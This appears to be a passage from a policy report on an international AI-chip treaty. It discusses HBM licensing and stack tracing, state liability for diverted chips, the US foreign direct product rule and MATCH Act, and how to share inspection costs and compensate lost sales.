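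South Korea has reasons to be cautious about imposing its own control on HBM. After it accepted an American missile defence system, China retaliated against Korean companies in 2017 and closed many of the retailer Lotte's shops. South Korea also faces pressure from the United States, whose trade office has proposed extra duties of up to 25% on Korean products (Lee 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). *US chip strategy can’t succeed without South Korea* (Lee 2026) argues that American policy risks putting heavy commercial burdens on the companies whose cooperation it needs. If China had signed the same treaty, it would have less reason to punish South Korea for licensing HBM. The treaty should also forbid the United States to use tariffs to influence those licensing decisions.

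### Licensing and tracing loose stacks

South Korea should license every transfer of loose stacks, including transfers within the country. Samsung makes both memory and logic dies and can package them itself, so one of its stacks could end up in an AI chip without passing through customs. Samsung and five other Korean companies are among the 24 packaging firms on the American approved list, according to 이. Inspectors would need access to any of these companies' plants that package HBM.

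The American rules contain a good model for the licence conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets companies from the United States and certain allied countries send older stacks, those scoring below 3.3, to packaging plants in China without applying for a licence. The chip's designer must buy the stacks directly from the supplier, which must ship them to the packaging plant without using a distributor. A plant owned by an American or allied company confirms in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent the chips to the designer.

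Any other plant must return the packaged chips to the supplier, which compares the number of stacks it sent with the number inside the chips. If the numbers differ by more than 1%, the supplier must hold back the chips and stop sending memory to that plant and designer until it has explained the difference. If it cannot, it must report the difference to the bureau within 60 days of finding it. With few exceptions, the packaged chips must also fall below the AI chip thresholds. The United States therefore requires this count for the least capable memory in the least capable chips, but a treaty should require it for all HBM.

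Totals alone can miss a substitution, so each stack should also have its own serial number. The industry standard for HBM already provides for one that a tester can read electronically. Memory makers would file the number, capacity and destination of each working stack, and packaging plants would file the numbers of the stacks in each chip. Inspectors would then treat a stack as missing if its number never appeared in a chip, on a scrap certificate or in an inspected warehouse, and would know that a record was false if the same number appeared in two chips.

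A plant could also declare eight stacks per chip and fit only six. Over 90,000 chips, that would free 180,000 stacks, enough for another 22,500 chips with eight each, and the declared totals would still agree. Inspectors could detect this by switching on a random sample of finished chips and reading how much memory each has.

### Comparing memory shipments with finished chips

The table shows how the comparison would work for one packaging plant in one quarter. The figures are invented, and every chip has eight stacks.

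| Item | Stacks |
|---|---|
| In the plant's warehouse at the start | 20,000 |
| Delivered, according to the memory makers | 800,000 |
| In the warehouse at the end | −60,000 |
| Destroyed in front of inspectors | −4,000 |
| Stacks that should be in chips | 756,000 |
| Stacks in the 90,000 chips the plant declared | 720,000 |
| Missing | 36,000 |

The missing stacks would be enough for 4,500 undeclared chips. If the plant blamed theft or an error, inspectors could ask for the missing serial numbers. If the plant's declared chips instead contained 770,000 stacks, 14,000 of them must have come from an undeclared source, perhaps a memory maker that was hiding part of its output.

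The 1% margin in the American exception would be too generous for a strict treaty if it reset each quarter. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. One per cent of 800,000 delivered stacks is 8,000, which at five stacks per chip is enough for 1,600 H100s, or a hundred clusters of the largest size allowed without monitoring. Unexplained differences should therefore carry over from one quarter to the next. A plant that diverted 0.9% each quarter would always stay under the limit if the count reset, but with carry-over it would exceed 8,000 stacks in the second quarter.

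This method finds only chips that use HBM. Cerebras and Groq, two American companies, have designed AI processors that rely on memory built into the logic die, and other chips use graphics memory. If a treaty made HBM scarce, more designers would probably choose these alternatives, so inspectors would still need the wafer count in Taiwan.

### Whether costly memory justifies a large duty

South Korea supplies about half of an AI chip's components by cost, but its share under the Shapley value is only 16%. A negotiator who wanted to give it the largest duty would cite the first figure, which is good evidence of who earns the money. The four largest designers spent about $30 billion more on components in 2025 than in 2024, and about $20 billion of the increase went to HBM, according to Epoch AI. Since Korean firms sell most HBM, South Korea can afford to pay for inspections of its own memory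 plants and help pay for inspections elsewhere.

However, part of that income probably comes from a shortage. All three HBM makers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects memory to remain a bottleneck through 2027. While the shortage lasts, Micron has no spare output to replace Korean memory, so a Korean refusal would be unusually effective. Later, Micron could move more of its wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, although it has said that HBM3E takes about three times as many wafers per gigabyte. A duty based on 2027 prices might therefore reflect South Korea's earnings and power to stop production when both are near their peak.

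The same duties would have to cover Micron, an American company that makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. If a treaty assigned memory duties to the state where a plant is located, Taiwan and Japan would take on part of the work, and the United States would have to make Micron's headquarters cooperate.

Korean firms also depend on foreign tools. Epoch AI cites reports that large customers have offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and EUV machines, but SK hynix still needs ASML to deliver the machines. The US export control list includes tools for etching the holes through HBM dies. Measuring each country's contribution by component cost leaves out the toolmakers, so it overstates South Korea's own contribution.

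This dependence may not last. Samsung and SK hynix have tested Chinese tools in case the United States tightens its controls on exports and servicing, according to the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026). The Chinese tools cost 20–30% less than Western ones. A treaty should guarantee tools and servicing to memory plants that accept inspection, or it will give them another reason to switch to Chinese suppliers.

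SK hynix also depends on Taiwan for the base die of HBM4, which TSMC makes for it. Samsung makes its own, and Micron has chosen TSMC for the version after HBM4. Taiwan could therefore stop production of SK hynix's newest memory as well as the packaging of the finished chips. South Korea's 16% would not change, because that calculation already treats Taiwan as indispensable, but a large part of the most expensive component would no longer be a purely Korean contribution.

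The outside foundry helps inspectors, because every stack has exactly one base die. Suppose TSMC delivered 1,050,000 base dies, and SK hynix declared 960,000 working stacks, 60,000 rejects and no unused dies. SK hynix would have to explain what happened to the other 30,000, and inspectors could ask before any of the memory reached a packaging plant.

The high price of memory is a reason for South Korea to pay more, with payments that fall if memory prices fall. Its reporting duty should be extensive because its two companies ship so many of the world's high-bandwidth memory stacks.

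## When a supplier state fails or refuses

The supplier states' duties overlap. The United States registers a chip's design, Taiwan counts its dies and South Korea traces its memory, so if AI chips disappear, more than one government has probably made a mistake. A treaty has to settle who pays for the harm, and what happens if a government refuses to do its part. When a government refuses, compensation helps much less than finding another state that can stop the same chips.

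### An invented diversion

Suppose a shell company applies to register a chip design, and American officials approve the application without finding out who owns the company. TSMC makes the dies. Taiwan's government lets TSMC send them to a small local packaging plant that inspectors do not monitor. South Korea licenses 80,000 stacks of HBM for the same plant without asking why it needs them. The plant assembles 10,000 undeclared chips, and a criminal group runs them in a country outside the treaty. The group uses the chips to break into the control systems of Portugal's electricity grid, and the resulting blackout costs Portugal $900 million. Nobody can find the group's assets, and the country where it operated will not pay.

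Portugal, a party to the treaty, turns to the supplier states. The Netherlands and Japan did everything the treaty required of them. Each of the other three broke a duty, and each could have stopped the chips on its own. Whether any of them also aided a wrongful act by the country that hosted the group is a separate legal question.

### Each state answers for its own duty

States normally answer only for their own conduct. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that puts customary law into writing, started from this principle in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Article 47 covers cases where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, for example because they run an agency together. The injured state can pursue any of them but cannot collect more than it lost, and a state that pays keeps any claim it has against the others.

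Nauru's case against Australia shows that a state can be sued alone over a duty it shared with others. Australia, Britain and New Zealand administered Nauru together while it lost much of its land to phosphate mining. In 1989 Nauru sued only Australia, and the International Court of Justice let the case proceed. Australia settled for A$107 million in 1993, and Britain and New Zealand later contributed A$12 million each.

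Portugal's position is weaker because the three governments broke three different duties. Under the Commission's commentary, a court would then assess each state separately, by its own conduct, but the commentary gives no formula for dividing the damage. Past judgments support both full and divided liability. In 1949 the court ordered Albania to pay Britain the full cost of damage from mines in Albanian waters, about £844,000. Someone else had probably laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible because it had known of the danger and given no warning. In a 2022 judgment on Uganda's war in the Congo, the court said that one contributor may sometimes have to repair the whole injury and that at other times a court should divide it among the contributors.

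A treaty could remove the doubt by limiting each careless state's liability to an equal share, here $300 million. Governments would like the limit, since none would have to pay for another's mistake. But if Taiwan did not pay, Portugal would lose $300 million and could not take Taiwan to the International Court of Justice, where only states can appear.

### All answer for the whole

The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, which André Nollkaemper and five other scholars published in 2020, would help Portugal more. They apply when several wrongful acts contribute to an "indivisible injury", which cannot be divided into parts with separate causes. The states then share responsibility even if they acted separately, and each owes full reparation. The blackout is such an injury, since no third of it can be attributed to Taiwan alone. Parfit reasons similarly about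 the four people who open a floodgate. But the principles do not bind any state, and they are partly proposals for what the law should become, so a treaty would have to adopt the rule expressly.

The 1972 Space Liability Convention, which is in force, already divides liability among states for damage caused by spacecraft. If satellites from two states collide and the wreckage harms a third state, the third state can claim its entire loss from either of them. The two then split the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish how much each was at fault. States that launch something together are also jointly liable, and they can agree beforehand how to divide the cost.

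Under this rule Portugal could claim all $900 million from the United States. Suppose arbitrators assigned 50% of the fault to the United States, 30% to Taiwan and 20% to South Korea. The United States could recover $270 million from Taiwan and $180 million from South Korea, leaving it to pay $450 million. If the arbitrators could not compare the mistakes, each state would owe $300 million. If Taiwan refused to pay its $270 million, a sensible treaty would divide the shortfall between the other two in proportion to their fault, so the United States would pay about $643 million and South Korea about $257 million.

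The convention is a better precedent for how states pay than for which states pay. It makes a state liable if it launches an object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A state whose companies only sold the rocket's engine is not liable. An AI treaty would therefore have to extend joint liability to suppliers, but should do so only for those that broke a duty. The convention has also produced only one claim so far, after a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor crashed in northern Canada in 1978. Canada asked for about C$6 million and accepted C$3 million. The Soviet Union was the only launching state, so the rules for dividing payment between states remain untested.

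Joint liability can also weaken a state's incentive to take care, because the state can share the bill for any damage. In an earlier example, a $40 million inspection in Taiwan would have prevented $100 million of damage. If Taiwan expected to recover two-thirds of any bill from two other careless states, inspecting would save it only about $33 million, less than the inspection would cost, so it might not inspect. The treaty should therefore also fine a state for each breach, whether or not damage follows, and not let it pass the fine on to others.

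### One answers for everyone

Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, only the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident, even if it was not at fault. The operator must carry insurance or other security, and it can recover from a supplier only in narrow cases, such as when their written contract allows it. Victims therefore know whom to sue, and suppliers do not each have to insure against the same accident. Suppliers wanted the rule too, since American manufacturers in the 1950s were unwilling to sell reactors to Europe if one faulty part could ruin them. When India gave its operators wider claims against suppliers in 2010, American reactor makers stayed out of the Indian market for years.

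Applied literally to AI, this law would make the data centre's operator pay and free every supplier state from liability. That could work for a declared data centre with insurance, but in the Portuguese case the operator is a criminal group. Even a legitimate operator can owe more than it has. Japanese law required the owner of the Fukushima plant to hold ¥120 billion in financial security. Compensation for the 2011 accident has exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times that amount, so the state had to provide finance.

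Drafters could instead make one supplier state responsible for undeclared chips, most naturally the state where the chips are packaged. Portugal would then have a single claim, against Taiwan. But the American officials who approved the shell company would have no financial reason to be more careful, and Taiwan would bear the consequences of other governments' mistakes as well as the heaviest inspections.

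| Who answers | United States | Taiwan | South Korea | Portugal's loss if Taiwan does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each for an equal share | $300m | $300m | $300m | $300m |
| All for the whole, divided by fault | $450m | $270m | $180m | None |
| The packaging state for everyone | None | $900m | None | $900m |
| The data centre's operator for everyone | None | None | None | $900m, whatever Taiwan does |

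Joint liability is the best rule for diverted chips, because the injured state does not have to wait while the suppliers argue about fault. The nuclear rule suits declared data centres, where inspectors can identify the operators and insurers can charge them premiums. No government could pay for the kind of disaster that the MIRI draft is meant to prevent, so neither rule would be much use after one.

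### When another state can make up for a refusal

A refusal is easier to make up for at some steps than at others. One willing supplier of an indispensable input can stop chips even if another supplier is reluctant. If Taiwan kept packaging chips for a forbidden buyer, South Korea could stop sending memory to the packaging plant, and the plant's shipments of AI chips would fall after about eight weeks. Taiwan could also refuse to package South Korean memory if South Korea would not control its memory exports.

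Machines are different because a buyer that has enough of them needs the other suppliers less. If the Netherlands kept selling immersion machines to an undeclared factory, Taiwan could do nothing about the wafers it printed. Only the states that supply parts for the machines, mainly the United States and Germany, could intervene. The United States therefore concentrates on equipment when it uses its own law to replace an ally's missing controls, mainly through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR).

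### How the FDPR works

The rule has several versions for different goods, but they follow the same steps. For example, the maker of a Japanese etching machine might want to ship it from Japan to a Chinese chip factory.

1. American officials look at how the company made the machine. It is a "direct product" if its maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant whose main equipment came from such technology. Under some versions, a chip inside the machine is enough if someone made that chip with American tools.
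2. They look at where the machine is going. Each version applies only to certain countries, companies or uses.
3. They check for an exemption. The American rule of December 2024 on chipmaking equipment exempts states with equivalent controls of their own.
4. If there is no exemption, American export law covers the machine even though it never enters the United States, and the Japanese company needs an American licence.
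5. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides on the application, often under a presumption of denial. A company that ships without a licence risks fines and the loss of American supplies.

A separate test depends on how much controlled American content a foreign product contains. For most destinations, the product is covered only if that content exceeds 25% of its value. A $50 million machine with $500,000 of such parts would be at 1%, so this test would not cover it. If the limit were zero, as the United States has already made it for some lithography machines, the same machine would need a licence.

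The FDPR can be very effective. In 2020 the United States used a version of it to bar TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and TSMC obeyed, although Huawei later obtained dies through Sophgo. The rule works because foreign companies need American technology more than they need any one customer. Its most severe penalty is hard to use against ASML, however, because without American light sources ASML could not deliver machines to Intel, Micron or TSMC either. A fine, or a ban on using American parts in particular machines, is a more believable threat.

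### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would use this power to set a deadline for allies. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026, first in the U.S. House of Representatives (*Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026) and then in the U.S. Senate (*Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026). The two bills have the same basic procedure. American officials would have 60 days to list the equipment that China and a few other "countries of concern" cannot make in volume and at comparable quality. The list would have to include all immersion DUV machines and the tools for making the vertical connections in HBM. Meanwhile, diplomats would ask allies to stop selling this equipment to those countries, and to stop supplying or servicing anything in listed factories that is subject to American law, including foreign goods with any American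 content.

If an ally has not adopted equivalent controls by the deadline, the United States imposes its own. It can claim authority over the ally's machines directly, restrict how the ally uses essential American components, or do both. It can lift these controls once the ally adopts equivalent ones, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its own. Plants that foreign companies already operate in China, such as SK hynix's memory plant in Wuxi, are mostly exempt.

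Later texts were less strict. The bill's House sponsor offered a replacement before a committee vote on 22 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). In June, the sponsor proposed adding similar language to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). That amendment would also have officials consult allies when they list equipment.

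| Text | Deadline for allies | Possible extension | Sales to listed factories | Servicing there | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, 2 April | 150 days | 90 days | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | After 5 years |
| Senate bill, 13 April | 150 days | 90 days | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | None |
| House substitute, April | 240 days | 60 days | Presumption of denial | Licence required | After 5 years |
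| House amendment, June | 240 days | 60 days | Presumption of denial | Licence required | After 5 years |

Officials have some room to approve a sale under a presumption of denial but practically none under a policy of denial. The missing expiry date is another real difference between the House and Senate bills, although ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls them identical in substance. The Senate bill also sets a test for acting against an ally, requiring officials to certify, country by country, that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Netherlands could decline to certify this, whereas the House bill would only require it to list the countries that had fallen short.

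The Senate bill would also count China as having caught up only if Chinese factories could meet 75% of demand from the countries of concern, with tools that chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use. But officials would apply this test as of the day the act became law, so later Chinese progress would not remove a tool from the list.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the defence bill. In August Semafor reported that the White House opposed the MATCH Act and the two bills on chip sales and tracking. By late November congressional negotiators were discussing whether to include it in the defence bill, and on 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman endorsed doing so. The version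 under discussion would give allies 150 days and require an American licence for servicing instead of banning it, according to Faisal.

The act was still not law on 8 December, and its prospects had become less certain. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said that it was too broad and might slip to the following year if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was about to travel to Washington to argue against it. If the president signed the act on 20 December 2026, the allies' deadline would fall between May and October 2027, depending on which text passed and whether officials granted the extension.

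### The sponsors' case

The sponsors of the MATCH Act argue that unequal controls hurt American companies without stopping China. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts says that the current arrangement "puts American companies last". American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron are. Ricketts adds that controls on named companies are easy to evade through front companies, so the bill would apply controls on the most important equipment to whole countries.

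The excuse that someone else will sell is also an argument for supplier states to act together, and it is a good argument for etching and deposition tools. When an American company has to refuse an order for these tools, Tokyo Electron may win it, and the factory gets its machine anyway. The argument does not apply to immersion lithography machines, which no American company sells, so the case for controlling ASML's machines has to rest on security alone.

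The servicing provisions would probably have the largest effect. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the tools would stop working within a year without the full-time staff whom ASML and Tokyo Electron keep in Chinese factories. Like ASML's chief executive, ChinaTalk expects others to take over the work, because many of these engineers are Chinese citizens or work for Chinese subcontractors, and the factories could hire them. Parts would be harder to replace than staff. An immersion machine needs a new laser from time to time, usually from Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. The Chinese firm Beijing RSLaser might supply a substitute, but nobody seems to know how well it would work.

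### The Dutch and European case

Dutch minister Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the US chip export control bill goes "way too far" and that, if it passes, the Netherlands will ask the American government not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The Dutch government objects above all to another country deciding what Dutch companies may export. It also expects the bill to harm chip industries elsewhere in Europe. It first aimed to get the bill removed from the defence package (Xinhua, 2026, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*). Ten Dutch lawmakers also wanted the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's application outside the United States.

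*US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese customers accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, and that the company expects about 20% in 2026. According to ChinaTalk, allied companies earn as much as 25% of their income from servicing tools in China. That share must be too high for ASML, because servicing and upgrades worldwide brought in only 25.1% of its sales.

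Other European governments have supported the Dutch. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says that the existing European controls have "no leakage", which is hard to accept while Dutch law probably leaves some repairs on older machines uncontrolled. He also says that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". That is a fair principle, but the sovereignty argument is about who decides on controls, so it gives the Dutch no reason to reject the same controls in a treaty they had helped to write.

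The European Union could respond by adding the MATCH Act to the list in a 1996 regulation that forbids companies to comply with certain American sanctions. ASML would then be unable to obey American law without breaking European law. A similar conflict arose in 1982, when President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to carry on, and a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union despite the ban. Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months.

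ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would cause a comparable crisis. Europe regarded the pipeline as vital to its energy supply, whereas sales to China matter mainly to particular companies, and the United States has discussed these controls with its allies for years. The Netherlands and Japan have also tacitly accepted American action against smuggled tools under the FDPR. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, European companies mostly gave in and left Iran, although the 1996 regulation forbade them to comply. ASML would probably give in too, since it cannot build an EUV machine without Cymer. But a state that gives in to a threat is likely to do the minimum afterwards, and a treaty needs Dutch officials to report problems that Washington would never find.

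### Japan and China

Japan seems to have left most of the public argument to the Europeans, although the bill would also affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Chipmaking equipment is Japan's second-largest export to China, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom the sponsors quote. Japan has reason to be cautious, since China restricted its sales of a chipmaking chemical in September and Japan relies on the United States for its defence. Japan would also gain from the bill if the rules hurt its competitors as much as its own companies. Tokyo Electron would more readily accept a servicing ban that also applied to ASML than one that Japan adopted alone.

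China opposes the bill. In July it denounced the attempt to put the three measures into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese scholars whom Chen quotes in a state newspaper argue that Washington is making its allies bear the burden of its own rivalry with China, and that companies will avoid even lawful projects if two governments' rules conflict. These arguments serve China's interests, but the point about conflicting rules is sound. China has also been trying to win over the Dutch. When their foreign minister visited Beijing on 25 November, the two governments issued a joint declaration that reaffirmed their consultations on export controls.

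China would start responding before the deadline, because a public notice period of 150 days gives its factories time to buy machines and spare parts. The bills require officials to report what they have done about stockpiling before those officials can extend the deadline, but do not limit purchases during the first 150 days.

The MATCH Act would also be an obstacle to a treaty that included China. It identifies factories largely by nationality and ownership, and the original House text covers any plant that certain companies have ever owned, so a Chinese factory could not leave the list by admitting inspectors. If an American president agreed to sell machines to inspected Chinese plants, Congress would first have to change the law, or wait for it to expire after five years if the final version included the House's time limit.

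### A treaty alternative

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, Japan and most members of NATO coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. It had common lists of restricted goods but no treaty and no penalties of its own. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, and in 1988 Congress imposed sanctions on both companies. If a treaty on AI chips set minimum controls without a way to enforce them, the United States would probably go back to enforcing controls itself through the FDPR.

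The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better model. Its parties may not trade these chemicals with states outside the treaty, but they can treat such a state as a party if they jointly find that it meets the same standards. Like the MATCH Act, the protocol puts pressure on states that stay out and rewards equivalent controls, but all its parties decide together what is equivalent.

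An AI treaty could use the same approach in four steps.

- **Minimum controls.** An annex would list the machines, parts, software and services that every supplier state must license, and the undeclared plants to which it must refuse them. Any state could be stricter.
- **Notice.** A government that could not meet the minimum, or planned to relax a control, would tell the others 90 days ahead. Until the matter was settled, it could license no more than its recent monthly average. If it had been approving four machines a month, a buyer could obtain 20 in five months but could not rush through 40.
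- **Consultation.** The parties would meet within two weeks to discuss the reasons, including any request for compensation. If they could not agree, an independent panel would have 60 days to decide whether the state was in breach.
- **Collective measures.** The other suppliers would then withhold what the forbidden sales needed, and nothing more. If the Netherlands insisted on supplying an undeclared factory, the United States would stop providing light sources for those machines and Germany would stop providing optics, while parts for TSMC's machines kept flowing.

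The strongest objection to this procedure is that it is slow. ChinaTalk notes that years of friendly negotiation with the allies have achieved little, and a government wanting to protect a large customer could use every meeting to stall. The treaty should therefore copy the MATCH Act's best feature, a deadline with an automatic consequence. Collective measures would begin when the panel found a breach, unless the other parties agreed to hold them back. If a machine was already on its way to the port, any supplier of its parts could demand a 30-day hold while the panel reviewed the evidence.

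In return, the United States would have to give up using the FDPR against states that were following the procedure. It would gain a safeguard against its own failures, which the FDPR cannot provide because it only helps when other countries' controls fall short. If Washington let Nvidia sell 100,000 chips to an undeclared data centre, Taiwan could stop making dies for that design until the chips were in a declared building, even though none of the other supplier states yet has a real equivalent of the FDPR. Taiwan would be very reluctant to do this alone, because it depends on American weapons, so South Korea would have to withhold the memory on the same day.

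## Dividing the costs and the votes

Under a treaty, the supplier states' companies would lose sales, somebody would have to pay for inspections, and excluded buyers might retaliate. Inspections would probably cost the least. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends a little over €150 million a year from its regular budget on nuclear inspections, while ASML alone could lose billions of euros in sales. Negotiators should therefore settle who covers lost sales before they argue over the inspectorate's budget.

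### Lost sales

China is the largest market that current export controls restrict, so sales there give a rough idea of what each state could lose.

| State | Company and product | Sales to customers in China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, less advanced chips | $2.4 billion in its latest quarter |
| Taiwan | TSMC, chips of all kinds | About 11% of revenue in 2024 |
| Netherlands | ASML, machines and servicing | About €9.5 billion in 2025, or 29.1% of revenue |
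| Japan | Tokyo Electron, machines and servicing | Roughly two-fifths of revenue in the year to March 2025 |
| South Korea | Samsung, HBM | About $1.4 billion in December 2024, just before American controls |

Many of these sales would survive a treaty on AI chips, since TSMC's Chinese customers also buy chips for phones and cars. Only the Dutch figure comes close to estimating the loss. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) cites a Dutch newspaper's report that the machines targeted by the MATCH Act account for about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue in 2026. A fifth of ASML's 2025 revenue would be about €6.5 billion. ASML would lose less than that in profit, because it would save the cost of building the unsold machines. If it normally kept half the price after production costs, and other customers bought a third of the machines, it would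 lose about €2.2 billion in profit a year.

A treaty should compensate states only for sales that it stops and that national law would otherwise have allowed. Under this rule, South Korea could claim almost nothing for HBM, because American controls have already closed the Chinese market. The Netherlands could claim a great deal, because it resisted similar controls on older machines. The rule would therefore encourage states to resist controls until they are paid to accept them. Drafters could reduce the unfairness by lowering South Korea's contributions for a few years to account for the sales it has already given up.

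If China joined the treaty, some companies would gain. The MIRI draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties, so Nvidia could sell its best chips to inspected Chinese data centres, and Korean companies could sell the memory in each chip. Those gains should offset any claim for losses.

### Inspection and compliance

Companies would pay part of the inspection costs, for example by storing rejected dies and filing memory records. TSMC and SK hynix already keep most of the necessary data, so the added expense should be small relative to their revenue.

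Delay could cost more. Suppose inspectors held up 200,000 B200s for a week. At $32,000 each, the chips are worth $6.4 billion, and a week's interest on that at 8% a year is about $10 million. The buyer would also lose a week's use of the chips. The inspectorate should therefore have a deadline for releasing each shipment, and pay the interest if it misses the deadline without good reason.

### Retaliation by excluded buyers

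China has often answered trade restrictions with its own, and the damage has spread well beyond the companies in dispute. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, and carmakers around the world faced shortages within weeks, as Gore-Langton recounts. That dispute was about ownership rather than AI, but China could also block exports to a state that refused to sell it chipmaking machines.

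China can also apply pressure by restricting metal exports. It announced export controls on gallium and germanium in July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its first rule on immersion machines. The Stimson Center reports that Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, although it describes the controls as leverage in a dispute with the United States. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced its control on HBM, China banned exports of both metals to the United States.

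China can also punish one supplier in a way that benefits another. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory, which left Samsung and SK hynix free to take the orders. A treaty should forbid companies in other supplier states from filling orders that a buyer has cancelled in retaliation, at least for the product concerned.

Retaliation is hard to prove because governments usually give another reason. China, for example, said Micron had failed a security review. A treaty could avoid arguments about motive by helping any party whose trade with an excluded buyer fell sharply within, say, six months of a refusal to sell that the treaty required. Sharing stocks would often help more than money, since a factory without germanium needs the material itself. If China were a party, the treaty should treat punishing another state for carrying out its duties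 as a breach.

### Ways to share the costs

The simplest rule is for each state to bear its own costs. Nobody has to audit anyone else's losses, and companies have a good reason to keep compliance cheap. This works well for routine record-keeping but badly for lost sales. A Dutch minister would be more inclined to approve a doubtful licence application if refusing it meant an uncompensated loss for ASML.

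The United Nations scale is a ready model for basing contributions on ability to pay. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the shares for 2025 to 2027. The calculation starts from each country's national income, averaged over three-year and six-year periods, and reduces the shares of poorer and heavily indebted countries. No member pays more than 22% of the total.

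Taiwan has no entry on the scale because it is not a UN member. But the General Assembly charges two non-members, the Holy See and Palestine, at notional rates of 0.001% and 0.011%, so a treaty could set a notional rate for Taiwan. Taiwan's economy is roughly two-fifths the size of South Korea's, so a rate of 1% would be about right.

The table shows three ways to divide $100 million of inspection costs among the five main supplier states. The second column scales up the UN rates so that these five states cover the whole sum. The third follows the division of a B200's price, leaving out the 5% that belongs to no particular state. The fourth uses the Shapley value with Micron supplying a fifth of the HBM.

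| State | UN rate | By ability to pay | By share of chip price | By Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $65.5m | $86.3m | $21m |
| Japan | 6.930% | $20.6m | $0 | $21m |
| South Korea | 2.349% | $7.0m | $7.4m | $16m |
| Netherlands | 1.298% | $3.9m | $0 | $21m |
| Taiwan | 1% (assumed) | $3.0m | $6.3m | $21m |

Under the Shapley value, Taiwan would pay seven times as much as its ability to pay suggests, and it would also face the heaviest inspections. The Shapley value is more useful for deciding who should act than who should pay. Dividing costs by chip price leaves out what ASML and Tokyo Electron earn from AI, though these companies would also lose sales under the treaty.

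Supplier states also probably should not pay for all of the inspections, since every country would benefit from preventing an AI disaster. If China joined the other five and they divided the cost by ability to pay, the United States would pay about 41%, China 37%, Japan 13%, South Korea 4%, and the Netherlands and Taiwan about 2% each. If every UN member contributed, the American share would fall to about 22%.

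Relying on one large contributor is risky. casquebleu, in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, estimates that American arrears could exceed $5.3 billion in 2026. The United States could then lose its General Assembly vote in 2027, under a rule that suspends the vote of members owing at least two years' contributions. An inspectorate whose largest contributor fell similarly behind might run short of money and have to leave factories unmonitored.

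A levy on each chip would be more dependable because the inspectorate's funding would not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. Epoch AI estimates that about $52 billion was spent on AI chip components in 2025, enough to supply the components for about 8 million B200s. A levy of $12.50 per chip, or 0.04% of its price, would raise $100 million on that many. The packaging plant could collect the levy from the designer before issuing a serial number. Designers would probably pass some of it on to their customers, which is reasonable because the customers also profit from the chips.

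### A fund for lost sales

A larger levy could finance a compensation fund. If the fund covered 70% of ASML's hypothetical €2.2 billion loss in the first year, it would need about €1.5 billion, or €190 for each of 8 million chips, still less than 1% of the price. ASML would bear the other 30%, so it would have a reason to look for permitted customers. The payments could fall to zero over five years as the company adjusted.

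The Montreal Protocol has a fund of this kind, which pays developing countries the agreed extra cost of giving up ozone-damaging chemicals. UN sanctions show the risk of a vaguer promise. After the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, 21 states sought help with the resulting losses under an article of the UN Charter, but the article gives them only a right to consult the Council.

Companies would be tempted to claim compensation for losing customers they had invented. The fund should therefore calculate losses from signed contracts and past sales, not forecasts. It should also refuse claims for buyers that a company ought to have rejected anyway, such as Sophgo in TSMC's case.

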